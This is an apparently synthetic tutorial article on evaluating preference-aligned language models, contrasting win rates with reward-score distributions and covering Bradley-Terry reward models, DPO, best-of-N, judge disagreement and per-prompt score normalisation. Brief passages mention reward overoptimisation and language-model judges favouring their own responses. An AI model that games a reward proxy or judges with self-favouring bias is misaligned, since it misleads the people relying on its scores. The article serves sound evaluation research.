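# Comparing aligned language models by their reward-score distributions, not only by win rate

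## Policies, reward models and the two ways of comparing them

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. This second stage is called alignment or preference training. Afterwards, the developers want to know whether the new model answers better than an older or rival one. The usual measure is the win rate. Both models answer the same prompts, someone judges which response to each prompt is better, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the new model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Developers can also run every response through a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of each response, and compare the two models' scores. Because each model's scores form a distribution, developers can compare typical scores, spread and lowest scores rather than only a single percentage.

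### Policies and reference policies

Research on alignment takes much of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y, so the model is a policy π(y | x) that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Each response is one draw from that distribution. The same prompt may therefore get different responses, and a policy has a range of possible scores on each prompt.

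Preference training needs a competent model to start from. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers usually take a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model then usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before preference training. Developers keep a frozen copy of it to measure how far the new policy has moved. A win rate compares the new policy with a baseline, which may be the reference policy or a competitor's model.

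### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator or a language model chooses between two responses to a prompt. The reward-model data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, covered about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. People ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To build the reward model, developers add a small output layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, the score r(x, y).

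The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects scores with preferences:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one response scores 2.3 and another 1.3. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives about 95%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Each extra point of score multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.7.

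Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted probabilities fit the annotators' choices. For each pair in which y₁ is the preferred response, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. In the second case, the optimiser raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's.

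The formula uses only the gap between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Training therefore leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own. The usual training data also records only which response won, not by how much. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss for the strength of each preference, but dropped it for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the benefit shrank with scale. Without such a margin, the size of a score gap reflects how reliably annotators prefer one response to the other. A clumsy opening sentence that every annotator dislikes can therefore produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that half of them miss.

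(Two relatives share the name. Outcome reward models estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and process reward models grade the individual steps of a solution. The scores at issue here come from the preference kind, which gives one number to a whole response.)

### Three ways of aligning a policy

Preference training moves the policy away from the reference policy, and the standard measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over responses that the new policy generates, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become:

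D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, though practitioners often call it one. It is zero when the policies are identical and, in the original order, grows large when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy would hardly ever produce. Real models have far too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the new policy and averaging the difference in log-probability between the two models.

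KL-regularised reinforcement learning puts this quantity straight into the training objective. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(x, y)] is the mean score of the policy's responses and β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. A large β holds the policy close; a small one leaves more room to chase the score. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and pressing too hard on a proxy leads to overoptimisation, in which the score climbs while the responses stop improving or get worse.

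Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, starts from the policy that would solve the objective exactly. For that policy, the score of a response equals β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley-Terry formula can do without it, and the loss becomes

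−log σ( β · log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β · log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

with y₁ again the preferred response. Developers can minimise this directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. The loss rewards only a widening gap between the two responses, and Lambert notes that in practice the probability of both often falls, that of the rejected response by more. Some of the freed probability must go to responses that appear nowhere in the pairs, which is a good reason to look at what a DPO policy actually generates.

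Best-of-N does not train the policy. The reference policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Sampling and selection together still form a policy, because they give each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and this policy also has a KL divergence from the reference policy. Many papers put that divergence at exactly log(N) − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is an upper bound and that the true value can be lower. For N = 4 the bound is about 0.64.

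Any of these methods can reach a higher score by moving further from the reference model, so the mean score alone is a poor measure of a method's efficiency. Researchers therefore often plot the mean score against the KL divergence, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes, and look for the method whose curve lies above the others.

### One table, two comparisons

The table below shows invented scores. Policy A and a baseline, policy B, each answered four prompts, and one reward model scored all eight responses.

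| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Gap (A − B) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how tides work | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 | A |
| Draft an apology to a customer | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | A |
| Summarise a news article | 2.1 | 1.7 | +0.4 | A |
| List cleaning products that are dangerous to mix | −3.0 | 0.6 | −3.6 | B |

The win rate is calculated from the last column alone. Policy A scores higher on three of the four prompts, so its win rate is 75%, and most readers would conclude it is the better model.

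In ascending order, policy A's scores are −3.0, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.1, and policy B's are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.7. A's median is slightly higher (0.85 against 0.75), but its mean is much lower (0.2 against about 0.9), and its scores span 5.1 points against B's 1.4. Policy A is a little better most of the time and much worse once, on the one prompt where a bad answer could hurt somebody. Counting wins gives that failure the same weight as A's 0.2-point win on the apology letter.

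Even the 75% depends on the convention of counting the higher score as a certain win. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by 0.2 is only slightly more likely than not to be preferred. The four gaps translate into preference probabilities of 57%, 55%, 60% and 3%, which average 44%. If the formula described real annotators well and many of them judged these same eight responses, policy A would lose more comparisons than it won.

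Four responses from each policy are too few in practice. A reliable comparison needs many prompts and preferably many responses to each. Comparing the sorted lists also assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same thing on every prompt, and that assumption isn't justified without further work because each prompt's scores include an undetermined constant.

### Who decides a win

In the table, the reward model decided which response won. More often the decision is made by a judge, a person or a language model that sees two responses and says which is better. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) formally defines the human win rate as the average of annotators' choices between two responses, one drawn from each model, to randomly drawn prompts. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calls the human win rate the gold standard, but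 warns that it is expensive and that the size and nature of the worker pool can bias it.

Language models often replace human annotators, mainly because they cost less. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early and influential evaluation of this type. It tells the model to weigh factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to disregard the order and length of the responses, and then to pick one assistant or declare a tie. Some studies use both reward models and language-model judges. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose training pairs for DPO, used the same reward models and GPT-5-family judges to label preferences during training and to calculate win rates afterwards.

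The choice of judge can change the size of a result. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language-model judges compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the model it started from, and the trained policy won outright in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons, depending on the judge. A majority vote of human annotators gave it 50.7% wins, about 41% ties and 8.7% losses, while a majority vote of the model judges gave it 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses. If each tie counts as half a win, the totals are closer, at roughly 71% for the humans and 75% for the models, so part of the gap comes from the humans declaring more ties. The annotators were not experts and the test was small, but the human and model judges all favored the trained policy.

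Judges can also disagree on which of two systems is better. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models re-judge 4,000 comparisons among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous responses. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders. Han and Kim then ranked the systems by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the human voters' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two inexpensive models, each picked the same winner for 22 of them. GPT-6 Luna, also inexpensive, reached a significant verdict on only 14 and agreed with the voters on seven of those, no better than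 chance.

These figures measure how closely a judge matches Chatbot Arena voters. Each comparison has only one vote, so a judge that disagrees with the voters is not necessarily wrong. Arena, which runs the site, reported in September 2026 that language-model judges also favour their own responses, preferring them 70% more often than humans do.

A reward model is another instrument of this kind, with preferences learned from its own annotators. When it also decides the wins, the win rate is computed from the same scores but omits the sizes of the gaps between them. When a person or a language model decides the wins, a high win rate alongside disappointing reward scores has two possible explanations. The policy may win often by a little and lose rarely by a lot, as in the table, or the judge's criteria may differ from the reward model's. We therefore need to establish what the reward scores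 add to the win rate and when they can be trusted.

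## What a win rate measures and what it leaves out

A win rate is an average over three random draws: a prompt x, a response y from the policy π, and a response y′ from the baseline b. As a formula,

WR(π, b) = E[ w(x, y, y′) ]

where w is the credit that the policy earns in one comparison. Researchers set w in two ways, which can turn the same responses into very different percentages.

### Hard and soft win rates

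In the hard version, w is 1 if the policy's response has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower score, and ½ if the scores are equal. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses a hard win rate and assumes that people prefer one response to another exactly when its true reward is higher. In the soft version, w is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), so a response with a slightly higher score gets only slightly more than half a win.

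Suppose a policy outscores the baseline by 0.1 on every prompt. Its hard win rate, the share of comparisons in which it scores higher, is 100%. Its soft win rate, the share of votes it would get from annotators who behave as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, is σ(0.1), or about 52.5%.

Published win rates include both hard and soft ones. A single human vote is always 0 or 1, but the average of many votes approaches the soft win rate if the annotators' noise follows the Bradley-Terry model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities that a language-model judge gave to each answer, which also produces a soft win rate. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) has judges choose among five grades, from a clear loss to a clear win, and then collapses the grades to 0,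 ½ and 1, which produces a hard win rate. The two kinds of win rate are not comparable, even when both are 60%.

The soft version is sensitive to the size of a lead only while the lead is small. Increasing the lead from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, from 3 to 4 adds about three, and from 5 to 50 adds less than one.

### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the strongest defence of win rate. They ask which evaluations of a policy a developer can justify from preference data alone. They define an evaluation as a function that takes a policy, a baseline, a distribution of prompts and the annotators' preference probabilities, and returns one number. They require this function to have two properties.

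The first property, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the policy always gives the same response, and the baseline always gives another. The evaluation must then equal h(p), where p is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response and h is some strictly increasing function. Without this property, a policy could score highly by producing only the response that annotators reject.

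The second, prevalence-consistency, requires the evaluation to be linear in mixtures. If a policy behaves like π₁ with probability a and like π₂ otherwise, then

φ(a·π₁ + (1 − a)·π₂) = a·φ(π₁) + (1 − a)·φ(π₂)

where φ is the evaluation. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines. Each response then counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Ranking accuracy, a common check on whether a model gives the preferred response in a fixed set of pairs the higher probability, fails this requirement because the model may hardly ever generate either response.

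The proof is short. Any policy with finitely many responses is a mixture of policies that each give one response, and prompts and baselines break down in the same way. Linearity turns the evaluation into a weighted sum of simplest cases, and preference-consistency fixes the value of each. What remains is

φ = E[ h( P(y preferred to y′ | x) ) ]

which Zhang and Ranganath call an h-win rate. No other evaluation has both properties.

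If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h stretch some parts of the probability scale and compress others. The logit function, h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), stretches both ends. Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit by 0.04, and going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70, although the ordinary win rate rises by one percentage point in each case.

The logit also connects win rates with reward scores. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the logit of the preference probability is just the score gap, r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Averaging over all three draws gives

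logit win rate = (mean score of the policy) − (mean score of the baseline)

The second term is the same for every policy under comparison, so ranking policies by mean score gives the same order as ranking them by logit win rate. The undetermined constant for each prompt also cancels in the subtraction. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem is no reason to prefer the ordinary win rate to the mean score, although their title recommends understanding everything through win rate. Under Bradley-Terry, both measures satisfy the theorem and differ only in the choice of h.

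They also show that the choice of h makes no difference at the optimum. If Bradley-Terry holds, an unconstrained policy can maximise every h-win rate at once, against any baseline, by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Real policies never reach that optimum, and below it two choices of h can rank the same policies differently.

### What the premises exclude

No quantile is linear in mixtures of policies. Suppose one policy always scores 1, another always scores −3, and a third follows each of them half the time. The third policy's fifth-percentile score is −3, but linearity would require −1, the average of the other two policies' scores. The average of the worst 5% of scores and the variance aren't linear in mixtures either.

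A pass mark, such as the share of responses that annotators prefer to the baseline's at least 90% of the time, doesn't satisfy the other premise. It is linear in mixtures but not strictly increasing in p, because a response at 60% and one at 80% both count as failures. The theorem also rules out the hard win rate whenever annotators are noisy, since a response that 51% of them prefer and one that 99% prefer both count as full wins.

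Whether a deployer should accept linearity depends on how the harms combine. If each poor answer from a chatbot wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, twice as many poor answers do twice the damage, and an average is a sensible summary. In a hospital, though, one dangerous answer might end the deployment, and the hundredth would add little to the damage. The evaluator chooses the distribution of prompts, so she can partly correct for this by giving medical prompts more weight, but she has to know in advance which kinds of prompts will lead to dangerous answers.

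A linear measure can still penalise rare disasters severely if h is steep enough near zero, as the logit is. The ordinary win rate is not steep there, so even the worst response, one that is certain to lose, scores only half a win less than a tie. The theorem identifies which averages respect preference data, but it is no reason for a deployer to look only at averages.

### Many small wins and a few large losses

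In an invented example, a baseline scores 0 on every prompt. Policy A scores slightly above 0 on 90% of prompts and far below 0 on the rest. Policy B scores far above 0 on slightly more than half of the prompts and slightly below 0 on the rest. Policy A has the higher win rate against the baseline, even though Policy B has the higher average score.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and their probabilities | +0.1 (90%), −5 (10%) | +3 (55%), −0.1 (45%) |
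| Hard win rate | 90% | 55% |
| Soft win rate | 47.3% | 73.8% |
| Mean score | −0.41 | 1.605 |

A is far better than B by hard win rate. By soft win rate, A loses to the baseline and B beats it comfortably, and the means agree. The difference comes from A's score of −5, which counts as one loss in ten comparisons under the hard rule but lowers A's mean score by half a point under the soft rule. The means matter only if the sizes of the scores are meaningful; if only their order is, the last two rows of the table are meaningless.

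### Dependence on the baseline

This comparison also depends on the baseline. In a direct comparison, A wins only when it scores +0.1 and B scores −0.1, which happens 0.9 × 0.45 = 40.5% of the time. B therefore beats A 59.5% of the time, even though A has a much higher hard win rate against the baseline.

This couldn't happen if whole policies followed the Bradley-Terry formula, because each policy would then have one strength and every baseline would produce the same ranking. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the formula, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. Measured win rates depart from this rule. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Opus should then also have been 0.68, but it was 0.72.

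Small departures add up. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. That figure makes the disruption look worse than it is, since two near-equal neighbours need only swap places to count as a change, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is several generations old. Still, a better method was available. When Xu and colleagues had every model play every other and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to all the results, Kendall's τ with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena rose from 0.82 to 0.86. (Both figures include a correction for response length.)

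Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the exercise with more and newer models to find which baselines work best. They used 22 models, the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark and five judges, and compared each baseline's ranking with that from a full round robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, with a τ of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 0.818. The ranking based on Gemma had about five of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the one based on o3 had about 21. Against the human ranking, o3 was again the worst baseline, at 0.32, and the best reached 0.58. Very weak models also made poor baselines.

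The cause is saturation. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not affect the ranking of the other models. Win rates also saturate in the other direction, when a policy beats a weak baseline nearly every time. A policy that always scores 1 point above the baseline and one that always scores 10 points above it both have a hard win rate of 100%. On a 750-prompt benchmark, win rates of 98% and 99% differ by seven or eight prompts. This is a problem for preference training, where the natural baseline is the reference policy, because the better the training works, the more closely the win rates of later versions of the policy bunch together near 100%.

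Saturation also raises the number of prompts a comparison needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model has the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 of them. Only 45% of prompts are informative when o3 is the baseline, so the evaluator needs 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice the size of the benchmark. The judge's five grades give a coarse measure of how large each win was. At an average rate of informative prompts, keeping these grades instead of collapsing them to win, tie or loss reduces the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to about 930.

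### Cycles

Win rates can also form a cycle, so that no ranking fits them. This happens in the example if the probability of B's good response drops from 55% to 48%. Policy A still beats the baseline 90% of the time, but the baseline now beats B 52% of the time, and B beats A 53.2% of the time. The cycle comes from counting wins between spread-out distributions, not from inconsistent judgments, since one reward model put all the responses in a single order. Mean scores cannot form a cycle, and here they are −0.41 for A, 0 for the baseline and 1.388 for B.

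Judges also introduce inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues checked individual prompts to see whether a judge's preferences among three models' responses contradicted each other. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on about 4% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts, however far apart the models were. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour a response for being shown first or second, which affected over 96% of prompts for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo also contradicted itself on prompts where the order of the responses didn't affect any of its choices.

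*Can LLMs Rank?*, a 2026 paper on pairwise prioritisation, reviews recent studies and likewise concludes that intransitive judgements are common, vary with the model and the task, and get worse with weaker judges. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) adds that cycles should be expected when the alternatives are nearly equal.

Cycles seem to be much rarer between whole models. Xu and colleagues found no full cycle among their 20 models once they showed each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, probably because the consistent prompts far outnumbered the others. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) also reports none among four models on a financial task, but one of the four was clearly the best, and cycles would have been more likely in a larger, more varied set. An evaluator can probably ignore the problem when comparing two or three clearly different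 policies, but not when choosing among a dozen similar checkpoints.

How much the cycles matter depends on what causes them. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats them as a sign of unreliable judgements and proposes a method to filter them out, but acknowledges that some are genuine. A judge may prefer whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity, and that rule alone can produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows the same effect without judges. It counts metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which of two models is better, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

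Pairwise comparison has an advantage over reward scores when annotators' preferences form a genuine cycle. A reward model gives each response one number, and numbers always have a consistent order. If annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, no set of scores can represent their preferences, and a plot of the scores would not show the conflict.

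### Do preference data support magnitudes?

B has a higher mean score than A in the example, but Gui and colleagues would object to using mean scores at all. They argue that if we know a reward only through preference judgements, the judgements identify it only "up to monotone transformation", meaning that any relabelling that keeps the responses in the same order fits the judgements equally well. The scores in the example, from lowest to highest, are −5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 3. If we relabel them −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, every hard win stays the same, but A's mean becomes 0.70 and B's becomes 0.65, which puts A ahead.

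Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it induces when rewards are accessible only through pairwise comparisons. In that setting, they call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct". They therefore measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two responses is better. They also prove that a small error of this kind doesn't guarantee a good result in expected reward.

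The objection is decisive if annotators are perfectly consistent. If they are noisy, how often they choose one response over another also indicates how much better they consider it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 3 beats the baseline 95% of the time, but after the relabelling it scores 2, and the predicted rate falls to 88%. With enough repeated votes on the same pair, a developer could tell which set of scores was right. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, confirm that many random Bradley-Terry comparisons from one user would be enough to recover that user's utilities, apart from a constant shift.

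Real data rarely look like that. A typical preference dataset has one comparison per pair, drawn from many users with different tastes. Suppose 60% of users prefer response 1 by 0.4 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the other 40% prefer response 2 by the full 1.0, and a utility gap of 1.0 corresponds to 5 points of score. Response 1 then wins about 53% of comparisons, even though response 2 gives users more utility on average. The minority already votes almost unanimously for response 2, so an even stronger preference would barely change the count.

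Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 on the scale used above, so in the worst case users get roughly 40% of the utility they could have had. More data of the same sort would not lower this limit. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to achieve the best possible win rate against its toughest permitted opponent, comes closest to the limit. Standard training on a single reward model can do far worse. The result shows how much is lost without magnitudes, but it also favours a method built on win rates over one built on scores when a developer has only comparisons.

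Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, want to collect more than a record of which response won. They prove that no training method that relies only on that record can always select the model a developer would most prefer. Their proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their preference data are identical, so any such method picks the same model for both developers, even though they prefer different models.

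The proof assumes that each comparison has a fixed outcome, so one could object that noisy votes reveal how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum answer that the size of the gap reflects how much annotators agree rather than how much the difference matters, so correcting a spelling mistake can produce as large a score gap as correcting dangerous medical advice.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. Five annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6% to 10% longer per pair than only choosing the better response. In one test, the two models being compared differed on just three prompts, so annotators could also judge each model as a whole. A version of DPO trained on the prices matched their preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. When the researchers fine-tuned a full-sized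 chat model, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by its price, the new method scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%.

This evidence is promising but limited. Participants didn't pay real money, and people often overstate what they would pay. The weighted score also uses the same kind of prices that the method was trained on. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't use them, the new method won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 and ordinary DPO won 3.8%, so both were far behind GPT-4.

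If Whitfill and Slocum are right, their argument applies to ordinary reward scores as well as win rates, because most reward models are trained on the same comparisons. Even if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, policy A's score of −5 means only that they would choose that response over the baseline's about 0.7% of the time. Someone has to read the response to find out whether the fault is an embarrassing typo or a fatal dose.

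## Making scores comparable and estimating their distribution

Reward scores have no common zero across prompts. A score of −5 is alarming on a prompt where the baseline scores 0, but it might be ordinary on another. An evaluator therefore has to make the scores comparable before she combines many prompts in one plot. She then has to estimate the shape of the distribution from a limited number of responses.

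### Why each prompt has its own zero

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves in two lines that Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

σ(r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

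The rewards r and r′ predict the same preference probability for every pair of responses, so they have the same training loss, and no number of same-prompt comparisons can distinguish them. The constant that a trained reward model has on each prompt comes from accidents such as the random starting weights and from the way the network generalises. One reward model may therefore score a response 4 and another may score it −2, even if they make the same prediction for every comparison.

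Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to solve this problem to combine several reward models. They wanted to take the median or minimum of the models' scores for a response, which is meaningless if each model has its own constant. They therefore added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² for each training pair. If the two responses score 7 and 5, subtracting 6 from both removes the penalty without changing the gap between them. In every reward model, the midpoint of a typical training pair is then near zero. The scores still don't measure absolute quality, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones have the same midpoint.

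Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) defend this design in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* as a way to train better reward models. The predicted probability for such a pair depends on the difference between the two prompts' constants, so enough of these comparisons would determine every prompt's constant, up to a single constant shared by all prompts. But an annotator would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof, and it isn't clear what her answer would measure. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, avoid the problem.

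### What goes wrong in a pooled plot

If both policies answer the same prompts, C(x) appears in both scores on each prompt and cancels when we subtract one from the other. It therefore doesn't affect hard or soft win rates, or the difference between the two mean scores. If the policies answer different prompts, the constants no longer cancel.

A pooled density involves no subtraction. Its variance has two parts:

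pooled variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompt averages

The constants affect only the second part, but they can make it large enough to swamp the first.

Suppose each policy gives one response per prompt, each policy's scores are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and policy A scores exactly 0.1 higher than policy B on every prompt. The centres of the two pooled densities are 0.1 apart, and their overlap is 2Φ(−0.1/6), or about 99%, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The policies would look identical on a plot, yet A's hard win rate is 100%. If the evaluator drew one score at random from each pool without matching prompts, A's would be higher only 50.9% of the time.

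The hard win rate doesn't show how small the lead is. Plotting the per-prompt gaps avoids both mistakes, because the plot is a single spike at 0.1.

Pooling raw scores distorts the lower tail even more. Suppose responses to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompt averages still vary with a standard deviation of 3. The worst 5% of the pool then lies below about −5.2. On a prompt with an average of −6, a typical response is in that group. On a prompt with an average of 3, a response three standard deviations worse than usual scores 0, which is the middle of the pool. An auditor who read the lowest-scoring responses would mostly see responses to low-scoring prompts. A claim that one policy stochastically dominates another in pooled raw scores has the same weakness.

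Not all score differences between prompts are arbitrary. A reference policy may really be worse at proofs than at recipes, and a reward model may partly detect this. Same-prompt comparisons can't separate that difference from the arbitrary constant, so a correction that removes one also removes the other.

### Centring on the reference policy

The mildest correction is to subtract the reference policy's median score on each prompt:

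centred score = r(x, y) − median of r(x, z), with z drawn from π_ref

Adding C(x) raises both terms equally, so it doesn't change the result. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, centred their scores this way before plotting them together. The units stay the same, so a centred score of 1 is a one-point lead over the median reference response. A centred plot shows improvement over the reference policy but not absolute quality, because the reference policy's median score becomes zero on every prompt, whether its usual answer is good or bad.

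Estimating the median takes some work. Wang and colleagues generated 64 SFT responses per prompt to find the reference levels for a log-sigmoid transformation of the reward. They also trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the SFT scores from the prompt, so that they could estimate any quantile from a normal distribution. The 75th percentile, for instance, is roughly the mean plus 0.7 standard deviations. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the assumption that scores are normal, which is least reliable in the tails.

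Estimating a prompt's median score from too few reference responses widens the centred density. If the scores on each prompt are normal with the same spread, the density widens by about 13% with five responses and about 1% with 64. The evaluator should also estimate the median from different responses than the ones she plots. Otherwise the reference policy's density will be too narrow, and with one response per prompt, every centred score will be zero.

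### Dividing by the spread

Centring assumes that a gap of one point means the same on every prompt. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula: each response has a fixed true value, annotators judge it with some error, and the difference between two errors has the same logistic distribution on every prompt. If annotators' errors are typically twice as large on poems as on arithmetic, the same difference in quality produces half the score gap on poems.

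Dividing each centred score by the reference policy's standard deviation on that prompt removes this factor, but it also removes real differences in how much the responses vary. Suppose the reference policy's answers to a question about the capital of France have a standard deviation of 0.05, and its essays on a hard topic have a standard deviation of 2. An improvement of 0.1 on the first prompt becomes 2 standard deviations, and an improvement of 2 on the second becomes 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would prefer the improved answer 52.5% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second, so the standardised scores rank the two improvements in the wrong order. If the aim is only to compare two reward models with different units, dividing all of a model's scores by one overall standard deviation avoids this problem.

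Richer preference data might make the reward scale more trustworthy. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses annotators' response times as a clue to the strength of each preference, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Like reward scores, response times are not always comparable, because some annotators are quicker than others. The method therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as the work of one annotator. In tests with simulated annotators and known utilities, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data.

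### Replacing scores with quantiles

The most thorough correction replaces each score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

q(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ · P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), with z drawn from π_ref

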